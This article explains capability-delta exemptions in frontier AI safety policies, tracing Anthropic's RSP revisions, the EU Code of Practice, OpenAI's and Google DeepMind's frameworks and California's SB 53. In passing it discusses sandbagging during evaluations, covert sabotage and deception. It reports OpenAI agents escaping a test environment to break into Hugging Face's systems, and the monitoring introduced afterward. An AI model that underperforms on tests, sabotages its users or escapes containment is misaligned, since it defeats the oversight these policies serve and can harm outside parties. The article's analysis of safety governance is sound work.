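# Exemptions from full safety assessment for AI models no more capable than ones already assessed

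## What does it mean to exempt a model because it is no more capable than an earlier one?

A capability-delta exemption is a rule that exempts a new AI model from some or all of a safety assessment if its capabilities exceed an earlier model's by no more than a set margin ("delta" means difference). Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, carry out these assessments to learn whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers. They release new models several times a year, many of them modest revisions of the last, and the exemption determines which ones go through the whole assessment.

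Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had such a rule in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which required the longer round of testing only if a new model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have gone through that round. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it on February 24, 2026. In the European Union, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out lighter duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. The code is a companion to the EU's AI Act, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies can follow the code to show compliance with the Act, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

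### What a full assessment involves

A full assessment is the complete set of tests, threat analysis and sign-off that a policy or code requires. Anthropic called its version a comprehensive assessment. Staff first write down who might use the model to do harm, how they might do it, and which steps the attackers could not manage without help. Then they test whether the model provides that help. Some tests are sets of questions with known answers. Others are long practical tasks, or red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker. The most laborious are human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

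The results show the developer how far the model is from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

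Much of the work of testing goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A capable model can score badly because its safety training makes it refuse the question, the prompt is clumsy, or a software fault ends the run early. So testers use a version without the safety training, fine-tune it (train it a little further on examples of the task), connect it to tools and try better prompts. The European standard is that testers should be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model. They must also reduce the risk that a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

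At Anthropic, staff then compiled the findings in a report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release the model. If they chose to release it, they first shared the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Signatories of the EU code identify the risks, analyse each one and judge whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and repeat the process. They also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

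Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as an example of the time evaluators should have for most risks and most test methods. This includes designing or adapting the tests, debugging and running them, and analyzing the results. Every signatory must cover four risks: weapons of the kinds just mentioned, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and the manipulation of people on a large scale. Separate teams can work on these at the same time, but each team needs people with, for instance, a doctorate or three years' experience in the field, and enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Outside evaluators need much the same. Under its policy, Anthropic similarly aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month.

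A developer that gave each of six releases a year its own 20-day assessment would keep every team occupied for 120 of roughly 250 working days, before any work on improving the tests. Quick automated tests take far less time, and under the EU code developers already run such "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points throughout a model's life. With an exemption, the developer runs the quick tests on every model, and the result determines whether the full assessment is due.

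### The four parts of an exemption

Any rule of this kind needs a reference model, a measure of how much the new model's capabilities differ from it, a margin for how much difference is allowed, and a statement of what the rule waives. The example of an invented company shows how these parts fit together.

In January the company completes a full assessment of a model called Alder and finds it acceptably safe. Alder becomes the reference model, with which the company compares each new model. For the comparison it uses scores on an automated set of 100 tasks in biology and computer security, which takes an afternoon to run. Alder scores 60. The company sets a margin of 5 points above the reference model's score. If a new model scores below 65, the rule waives the expert red-teaming, the uplift study, the outside evaluators and the board's sign-off. The company still runs the automated tasks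 on each new model, because it needs the score for the comparison.

In April the company finishes Birch, which scores 63. That is 3 points above Alder and within the margin, so the company releases Birch based on January's findings. In July it finishes Cedar, which scores 67. That is 7 points above Alder, and exceeding the margin is a trigger, meaning an event or a measured increase that requires a full assessment. The company assesses Cedar in full, and Cedar becomes the new reference.

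If Birch had replaced Alder as the reference in April, Cedar would have been only 4 points above the reference in July, and exempt. A fixed reference stays at the last fully assessed model until the next full assessment, while a moving reference advances with each release, whether or not that release was fully assessed. Anthropic's policy had a fixed reference, because it specified a comparison with the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment.

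Real rules specify the other parts less neatly than the invented one does. Anthropic measured differences mainly in effective compute, which expresses better performance as the multiple of training computation that would have produced it. If a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training computation, it is 4x ahead in effective compute, even if the whole gain came from better algorithms. A 4x lead triggered a full assessment. So did six months' worth of accumulated post-training improvements, which are changes made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. Anthropic also counted better prompting and better supporting software. It measured these improvements in months because it had no good way to measure how much they added.

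The EU code has no numerical margin and allows "minor increases" in capability that bring no material increase in risk. For a model below Anthropic's standard, "no further testing is necessary", whereas the EU code exempts signatories only from certain duties, including the duty to bring in outside evaluators.

### Comparisons with other reference points

In the Alder example, the company compares a new model with a different model that it built and assessed itself. The same policies include two other comparisons that are easy to confuse with this one but have different reasoning behind them.

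A developer may compare a model with the same model before an update. Suppose the company gives Alder web access in March, or lets it spend more computation on each answer. People would still call it the same model, and under the EU code one "model" can have many versions with different tools or safeguards. A new model needs a full assessment unless the developer can justify an exemption, whereas an existing model's assessment stands until the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined it. According to Samwald and colleagues, such changes can include more post-training, new tools and more computation per answer. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new full process before releasing the changed version, though signatories need not redo parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

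The other comparison is with a rival's model, which nobody has to show is safe. The argument is that a new model adds little danger when an equally capable one is already available. Under the EU code, a signatory need not meet the security requirements against theft for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. Comparison with rivals can also count against a model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, drafted a sample policy for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Under this policy, the developer presumes that its model has reached a biological-weapons threshold if it performs about as well on the relevant tests as three rival models whose makers had already taken precautions.

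### The inference and what it rests on

A capability-delta exemption is based on the argument that if an earlier model was acceptably safe, a new model that can do no more, or hardly more, is acceptably safe too, so a second full assessment would only repeat the first. This argument assumes that the earlier finding was right, the comparison between the models is accurate, risk rises and falls with capability, and the surrounding conditions have not changed.

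The earlier model must be far enough below the danger threshold that a slightly more capable model would be below it too. Let *a* be Alder's true ability on the company's 100-point scale, *m* the margin, and *T* the score at which danger begins. An exempt model can be as able as *a* + *m*, so the rule is sound only if *a* + *m* < *T*. If *T* is 70, Alder's score of 60 plus a margin of 5 is 5 points below the threshold. But suppose that January's elicitation was poor and that Alder would have scored 68 with skilled testing. If the testers examine Birch in the same way, they underrate it by the same 8 points. The two errors cancel in the comparison, so the measured gap of 3 points is correct, but Birch's true score is 71, which is above the threshold.

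Something like this has happened, though with a wider margin. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, commenting on the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Responsible Scaling Policy), conceded that "there was significant under-elicitation" in earlier tests. The employee added that the thresholds were far enough away that the risk of crossing them even with better elicitation was low. That is a fair defence as long as the margin stays wide. When Anthropic later announced a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". The 2025 policy made some allowance for a thin margin. Testers had to forecast how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next full round of tests, and if a model came out just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further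 training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

The comparison is accurate only if the inexpensive tests detect the abilities that matter, and they can miss one that nobody expected. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, cites the case of language models beginning to learn new tasks from examples in the prompt, an ability that no one had predicted and that created new ways to misuse them. Campos uses this case to explain why developers should look for new sources of risk as well as test for familiar ones.

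A model's risk depends not only on its capabilities but also on its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what it has to act with, such as tools, internet access or computing power). Birch might match Alder on every biology task and be more inclined to deceive its users. It might also run at a tenth of the cost, so an attacker could run ten copies for the price of one. The EU code lists deception among the propensities that can give rise to risk, and the capacity to run many copies in parallel among the affordances. A signatory that claims the exemption has to take both into account. Anthropic's two triggers covered only capability, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could order a full assessment at any time.

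The surroundings include everything outside the model. Attackers learn better prompting, other companies publish tools that make any model more useful, and defences improve or weaken. Better test methods may also show that the January result was wrong. None of this changes the difference between Alder and Birch, so a rule based only on comparing them won't account for it. The age of the earlier assessment is a rough proxy for such changes, which is one argument for requiring reassessment after a set period.

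### Concentrated effort and accumulated steps

The case for exemptions is strongest where a developer trains several sizes of a model at once. Campos uses the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, in descending order of size. He explains that if the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them under the EU code. Sonnet and Haiku are less capable than Opus, the reference model, so the exemption rule needs no margin. All three were built at the same time, so the conditions around them have hardly changed. Campos also remarks that not many people understand the most advanced AI, and that fewer still understand how to manage its risks. Exempting the smaller models would leave these people more time for Opus.

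Proponents also argue that doing fewer assessments can make each one better. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic gave this reason for lengthening the interval between its own assessments. The argument has force if the developer spends the saved weeks on better tests, which a waiver does not by itself require.

A margin is harder to defend than an exemption for smaller siblings, because it exempts models that are more capable than anything the developer has fully assessed. One such release may be harmless, but several in a row could add up to a dangerous gain. If the invented company used a moving reference, four releases that each gained 5 points would take it from 60 to 80, well past the danger line at 70, without triggering a full assessment. A fixed reference would trigger one at the second release, when the total gain reaches 10 points. But this works only for gains that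 the 100 tasks measure. Improvements from better tools or fewer refusals could accumulate over several releases without raising the score.

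## How did Anthropic's "notably more capable" test work, and what replaced it?

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. Under the rule quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company would test its models for dangerous abilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". It would also test them every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which might make a model more useful without changing its test score.

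This rule set a schedule, so nobody had to compare a new model with an old one. But it also exempted any model released between two tests. If Anthropic finished a round of testing in March and released a model in April with twice the effective compute of the last one tested, the rule did not require another round until June.

Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next safety level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a summary by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The testing schedule mattered because Anthropic could keep that promise only if it tested often enough to tell when a model was approaching the next level.

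### The 4x step and the 6x buffer

Testing at every 4x jump is safe only if a model that passes is more than 4x away from danger, so the 2023 policy included a 6x buffer. The tests were supposed to show that a model would need roughly six times more scaling to reach the threshold. A model that passed could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold.

Post-training uses up some of that spare room. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, gives rough yearly growth rates from 2018 to 2024. Computation for training leading models grew about 4.2x a year, better algorithms added another 2.8x, and post-training another 3x, for about 35x in all. At 3x a year, *t* months of post-training multiply a model's effective compute by 3^(*t*/12), so the most a model can gain between two tests is about 4 × 3^(*t*/12), where *t* is the longest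 interval the calendar allows. With *t* = 3, this is 5.3x, which is within the 6x buffer. Anthropic called its post-training figure an informal estimate, so the result is rough, but it suggests that the numbers in the 2023 policy were consistent with one another.

In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic wrote that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the 6x buffer, because its methods could not give such predictions with confidence. Staff had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. The company judged the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

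Version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, dropped the fixed 6x buffer. Anthropic explained that the science of testing was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. Staff now had to use informal forecasts to argue that a model was "sufficiently" far below each threshold. The policy kept the 4x step, which limited how far a model could advance without a new assessment.

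### The comparison in versions 2.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0 also replaced the schedule with a two-stage comparison, made up of a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive assessment. Versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025) kept the same triggers, which remained in force until February 2026.

Staff ran preliminary assessments on new models and, when needed, on models already in use, to see whether a 4x lead in effective compute or six months of post-training made them "notably more capable". Staff were to look for the 4x lead on automated tests in risk-relevant areas such as coding and science.

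The policy needed both triggers because they cover different kinds of progress. Anthropic defined effective compute for a pretrained model, one that has just finished its main training run, so the measure doesn't count later work on the model. The time-based trigger was a proxy for that work.

Suppose Anthropic completes a comprehensive assessment in January and in April finishes a new model with 3x the effective compute of January's model. Neither trigger applies, so the company may release the new model without further testing. If the new model had 5x the effective compute, a comprehensive assessment would be due at once. Even if no model passes 4x, a comprehensive assessment is due in July. January's model would need reassessment then too, even if nobody has retrained it, because people will have had six months to find better ways of prompting it and connecting it to tools.

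An assessment triggered by the calendar could find nothing, since little might improve in six months. It could also come too late, if one good idea in the second month made every existing model much more useful.

The policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer add a comprehensive assessment but gave the officer no power to waive one. The officer did, however, decide how to interpret the policy, including imprecise phrases like "six months' worth". When version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that the job was passing from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Both were senior executives of the company whose releases extra tests might delay.

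An exemption also left little for outsiders to examine. Anthropic's promise to publish summaries of its assessments when it released a model referred to Capability Reports, which set out the findings and the case for release. Staff wrote these reports only after a comprehensive assessment, and the policy required no equivalent for a preliminary one. The promised documents therefore would not show whether an exempt model was at 1.2x or 3.9x.

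The officer could choose to set a step smaller than 4x for a model "just barely" below a threshold, but the policy did not define "just barely". If a model needed the stronger security standard and Anthropic had not yet met it, the company committed not to train any model of "comparable or greater" capability, which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute, leaving no margin. Staff would monitor each new model during training and pause if it reached the existing model's level.

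### Three months, six months and "routinely"

Anthropic extended the calendar trigger from three months to six so that teams could run fewer and better assessments. According to the first-year review, the most recent round had finished three days after the three-month limit, and staff had used the extra days to improve elicitation, which gave better results. Anthropic concluded that a longer interval would prevent "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

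The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a hurried test that underrates a model is worth less than a careful one. But a longer interval also lets a model gain more between assessments. With *t* = 6, the maximum gain under the formula above rises from about 5.3x to about 6.9x, more than the old buffer would have covered. Anthropic lengthened the interval and removed the buffer in the same revision.

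The outside criticism that drew the most direct answer was about the word "routinely". Under version 2.0, Anthropic would "routinely" test its models to see whether they were still far enough below the thresholds. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called the word "problematic" because it sets no deadline for testing, and argued that a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months would be better. The Anthropic employee who had conceded the under-elicitation replied that the objection contradicted itself, because the post had just described a rule under which an assessment is due once six months have passed and had then asked for that same rule.

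Another commenter thought the revision was meant to set when testing starts instead of when it ends. The 2023 wording seemed to require each round to finish within three months of the last, which is difficult when nobody knows how long testing will take, and is presumably why Anthropic missed the limit by three days. The same commenter accepted that the new wording did not quite amount to one assessment every six months. The post's author agreed that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, but objected that the wording makes it harder for an outsider comparing companies to state that Anthropic has clearly committed to something.

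The critic read the text correctly, although the employee was right about what Anthropic meant. The policy defined the trigger but not how often staff had to check whether it had been met. If they ran the preliminary assessment eight months after the last comprehensive one, the trigger would have been met two months earlier, and it would be hard to show that they had broken the promise to test "routinely". Even if they checked on the exact day, the comprehensive assessment could take about another month, and the policy said only that staff should "ideally" finish it in that time.

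The post's author worried more generally about testing at intervals. Testing every six months seemed acceptable while models were far from dangerous. Once models came close and progress sped up, the author thought people should be uncomfortable with a company that relied on a test from some months earlier instead of testing the final model before release. The author acknowledged that testing before every release delays the release and gives the company a reason to rush the test.

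### What Anthropic reported about its own compliance

The first-year review, which Anthropic published with version 2.0, is the company's most detailed account of how it carried out the 2023 rules. Besides the three-day overrun and the missing buffer, it listed two shortfalls. First, in its tests of autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without help, the company had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks with ones it thought better, although one reading of the policy would have required it to amend the text first. Second, some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques: chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers run a task several times and keep the best attempt.

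The missing techniques matter most for an exemption, because they can make the reference model look weaker than it is. Anthropic itself judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. Version 2.2 called for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether more flexibility was the right lesson. One commenter objected that the 2023 policy had tied stronger safeguards to test results, such as success on at least half of a set of autonomy tasks, whereas version 2.0 left the matter to the judgement of Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Another pointed out that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that under version 2.0 the two executives would approve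 or reject a written case that staff had already made. The first withdrew those parts of the criticism but maintained that the earlier policy's conditions had been more objective. The dispute concerned the thresholds, not the rule for when a comprehensive assessment was due. That rule still had its two numbers, and for the next sixteen months it was one of the more exact parts of the policy.

By early 2026 Anthropic was also using a test with no numerical threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. Sabotage here means an AI system covertly undermining the work of the people who rely on it. Anthropic made the promise because of a difficulty with one of its policy's thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It determined that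 Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. On February 10, 2026, it published the report on Opus 4.6, which it described as consistent with the promise.

Opus 4.5 was a fixed reference, but neither "clearly" nor "exceeding" had a defined measure, so the effect depended on how Anthropic interpreted the words. In this case, the company wrote the report even though it believed that the model was below the threshold. Two weeks later, a similarly unquantified phrase became part of the policy.

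### Version 3 and its "significantly more capable" models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on February 24, 2026 and contains neither the 4x trigger nor the six-month one. Anthropic's main stated reason for the rewrite was that if one company stops to add safeguards while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also wrote that AI was developing too fast for anyone to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic gives no separate reason in the document for dropping the 4x figure.

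The new policy centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic has committed to publishing every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. It describes how the models could cause a catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

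Between Risk Reports, a new model needs its own published analysis only if it goes far enough beyond earlier models. Anthropic has changed the wording of that condition since February.

| | Version 3.0 (February 24, 2026) | Version 3.1 (April 2, 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 8, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public release needs its own analysis if it is "significantly more capable" than | any model in the most recent Risk Report | any model in the most recent Risk Report | all models whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, in a Risk Report, a system card or elsewhere |
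| An internal model needs one within 30 days if Anthropic determines that it could pose | significant risks beyond those of the public models | significant risks beyond those of models in an earlier Risk Report | risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all models already analysed in public |
| A Risk Report covers public models as of | the day of publication | the day of publication | a date up to 30 days before publication |

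None of these versions attaches a number to "significantly", whereas "notably" came with a definition. A model 5x ahead in effective compute would have required a comprehensive assessment under version 2.2, but under version 3 Anthropic's managers decide whether a 5x lead is significant.

An advantage of the looser phrase in version 3 is that Anthropic can treat a large gain from post-training as significant on the day of release. Under version 2.2, assessment of such a gain could wait until six months had passed, because the compute trigger did not count it. The version 3 analysis must cover the model's propensities as well as its capabilities, although a change in propensities alone does not trigger the analysis for a public release.

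The trigger's consequences have also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards after a comprehensive assessment unless it could show that the model was far enough below the thresholds. If it could not apply those safeguards, it had to restrict the model. Under version 3, the trigger requires only that the company publish an analysis of how the new model changes the picture. Anthropic may still hold a model back because of that analysis, and since version 3.1 the policy has expressly noted that it may pause even where no commitment requires it. The steps for approving a Risk Report, including the notice to the board and the trust, are not written to cover these separate analyses.

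Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, and the condition for public releases stayed the same. The later change matters more. Suppose a Risk Report in March covers Anthropic's best model. In May the company releases a second model that is significantly more capable, and analyses its risks in the system card, the document published with a model that describes its tests. In June it releases a third model, slightly more capable than the second but far more capable than the first. Under version 3.0 the third model needs an analysis because it is significantly more capable than anything in the March report, but under version 3.4 it does not, because Anthropic has already published an analysis of the second model, which is almost as capable.

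This saves work, and there is little point in repeating May's analysis in June. But the reference now moves forward each time Anthropic publishes an analysis, and that analysis can be less thorough than a Risk Report. Anthropic wrote in July that it aims to hold Risk Reports to "a higher standard of thoroughness and coverage" than system cards, yet under the new wording a system card is enough to make a model part of the comparison. The wording lists the relevant risks as chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions, with potentially severe consequences), or automated research. Because the list uses "or", an analysis of only one of these would, read literally, be enough to bring a model into the comparison. Anthropic refined this rule in version 3.3 of the policy, in May 2026, according to the changelog.

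For models in internal use, the later wording also covers fewer risks. Version 3.0 referred to risks from any of the policy's thresholds, including the two for chemical and biological weapons, while version 3.4 lists only misalignment and automated research. This fits the fact that outsiders who want help with a weapon ordinarily cannot use a model that Anthropic keeps internal. The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the model meets the condition, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination.

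Version 3 resolves the complaint about "routinely", because "every 3-6 months" is a limit that outsiders can check. No public model goes unreviewed indefinitely, however small its lead over the last one. But under version 3.4, a Risk Report can describe Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date has to wait for the next report, which may come six months after the first. So a release that isn't "significantly more capable" could be on the market for almost seven months before a Risk Report covers it.

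Even then, a model may not get its own assessment. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, provided that it justifies the grouping. Like the old exemption, this assumes that what holds for one model holds for another much like it, but Anthropic now has to make that argument in a published document, which it did not have to do for a preliminary assessment. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic also notes that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that a developer would not need a new one for each release.

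The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request outside review of a Risk Report. But if Anthropic decides, in the time between reports, that a new model is not significantly more capable than the last, the policy does not require anyone outside the company to check.

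## When do other developers' policies and US state laws call for a new assessment?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both began with numerical triggers like Anthropic's 4x step, but have since replaced them with words such as "frontier" and "significant", which leave the companies to decide which models need testing. California now requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, so the wording of those policies can have legal consequences.

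### OpenAI's 2x trigger

In its draft *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), OpenAI committed to evaluating its models "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included evaluating them whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

The 2x figure set a minimum frequency for testing, so a model only 1.5x ahead of the last one tested would still need evaluation if its capabilities had changed meaningfully. At the yearly growth Anthropic estimated for computation and algorithms together, effective compute doubles in a little over three months and quadruples in nearly seven.

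The draft also allowed for progress that doesn't come from a new model. In one of its example scenarios, OpenAI's staff discover a much more effective way of prompting and revise their forecasts. They now expect the next model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity within six months, when it finishes training. The company then has to stop training that model until it has safeguards that would reduce the risk. A rule that only compared models' scores would not have required anything at that point.

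### The 2025 list of covered deployments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, replaced the draft on April 15, 2025. It applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if an existing Safeguards Report does not already address the risks. A Safeguards Report explains how the company will keep a dangerous capability from causing severe harm. The framework's rule on when to test does not use a multiple of effective compute. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

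OpenAI gives four examples of what the rule covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
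- incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

A footnote adds that if OpenAI has already determined that a model is below High, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This does not apply if there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Distilling a model means training a smaller one on its outputs, and quantizing it means storing its parameters less precisely so that it takes less compute to run.

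OpenAI's main rule compares a model with a danger threshold, whereas Anthropic's old rule compared it with an earlier model. The capability-delta exemption is in the fourth example and the footnote, but neither defines how large a "significant" increase is. The word "unexpectedly" is also odd, because an update that turned out much stronger, as OpenAI had planned, would not match the example. It could still fall under the main rule if it might reach a threshold.

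OpenAI runs what it calls scalable evaluations on every covered model. These are automated tests with preset scores that indicate a threshold may be near. The framework sets no tests for other models, so OpenAI has to run the tests that would reveal a significant increase only if it already has some reason to suspect one. Anthropic's policy at the time at least required a preliminary assessment to find out how far ahead a new model was. In practice, a large gain would probably show up in the ordinary benchmarks that every developer runs, such as coding tests, but a gain confined to laboratory biology might not.

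OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, and it also reviews the test results. If a covered model scores below the preset thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, and the model then skips the "deep dives", which include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. The invented company would do the same if it ignored the gap between Alder and Birch and ordered the expensive tests only for a model that scored 68 or more.

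OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so it needed tests that could keep up. Periodic deep dives would check that the quick tests were still reliable. OpenAI's explanation is also a reason to distrust triggers based on training computation. But version 2 has no numerical trigger, and no calendar trigger to replace it. OpenAI treats one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed".

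### GPT-4.1 and the smaller Gemini models

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, the day before version 2 of its Preparedness Framework came out. It did not publish a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Critics objected that the model was clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, especially at coding, and that outsiders depend on system cards to learn what testing a company has done. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3 and introduced no new kinds of input or output.

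That reply is a capability-delta argument, with o3 as the reference model. It is reasonable if OpenAI had fully assessed o3 and if GPT-4.1 was weaker in each of the dangerous areas, which is a narrower claim than being less intelligent overall. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company could have made the comparison on the day of release. The argument also covers only whether GPT-4.1 needed a full assessment, not whether OpenAI should have withheld the results of whatever tests it did run. A page or two comparing the two models would have answered most of the objection. In Version 2, OpenAI promises public results only for "major deployments", so it could make the same decision again.

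In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed, but did not commit, to test its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. By the formula used above for Anthropic's policy, a model could gain at most about 6 × 3^(3/12), or 7.9x, between tests, more than under either of Anthropic's rules. Later versions of Google DeepMind's policy replaced both numbers with looser wording about testing its most powerful models regularly.

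Google has also published model cards for smaller Gemini models that rely on a larger model's results instead of separate dangerous-capability tests. Campos made the same argument about Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku. It is stronger than the argument behind OpenAI's footnote, which lets a descendant improve on its parent by any amount short of "significant". But it depends on timing, because a small model released months after the larger one may have had newer post-training and could overtake it in a single skill, such as finding software flaws. Readers could check for this if the card gave even a few scores for both models in each risk area.

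### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18 OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI itself wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release.

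Meanwhile, OpenAI introduced a rule that compares models with a named one. Automated systems must now monitor all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools for models "of Sol capability or higher". Sol preceded Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. The threshold is fixed and has no margin, so the rule covers a model that matches Sol but not one slightly less capable. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how it measures "Sol capability". It may have set a threshold because it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. For Astra, it extended the monitoring to every use with tools.

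In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. When it announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, it was still applying the existing framework. By September 28, it was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing "any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It was still working on a framework to codify this.

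If OpenAI adopts that principle as written, a frontier training run will need the paperwork even if the new model is only a small gain over the last one, although "frontier" would still have to be defined. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. Because these reviews depend on the stage a model has reached, they would apply to a modest revision as well as to a flagship model, though the reviewers could presumably reuse much of the earlier evidence.

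OpenAI has also returned to the idea of a numerical measure. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers track their progress by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts text (lower is better). According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to cross a shared limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

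OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that a company should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This requirement would apply at fixed levels, regardless of how much more capable a model was than the previous one.

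Pachocki concedes that reasoning step by step makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. So the measure misses some gains in capability, as did Anthropic's effective compute, which left out post-training. Developers also use different test data. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. No other developer had agreed to the plan when Pachocki announced it.

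### What "substantially modified" means in California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Large developers' reports must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their own published frameworks. The act does not itself require new tests or specify how much more capable a model must be before they are due.

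The act also does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must describe in its framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

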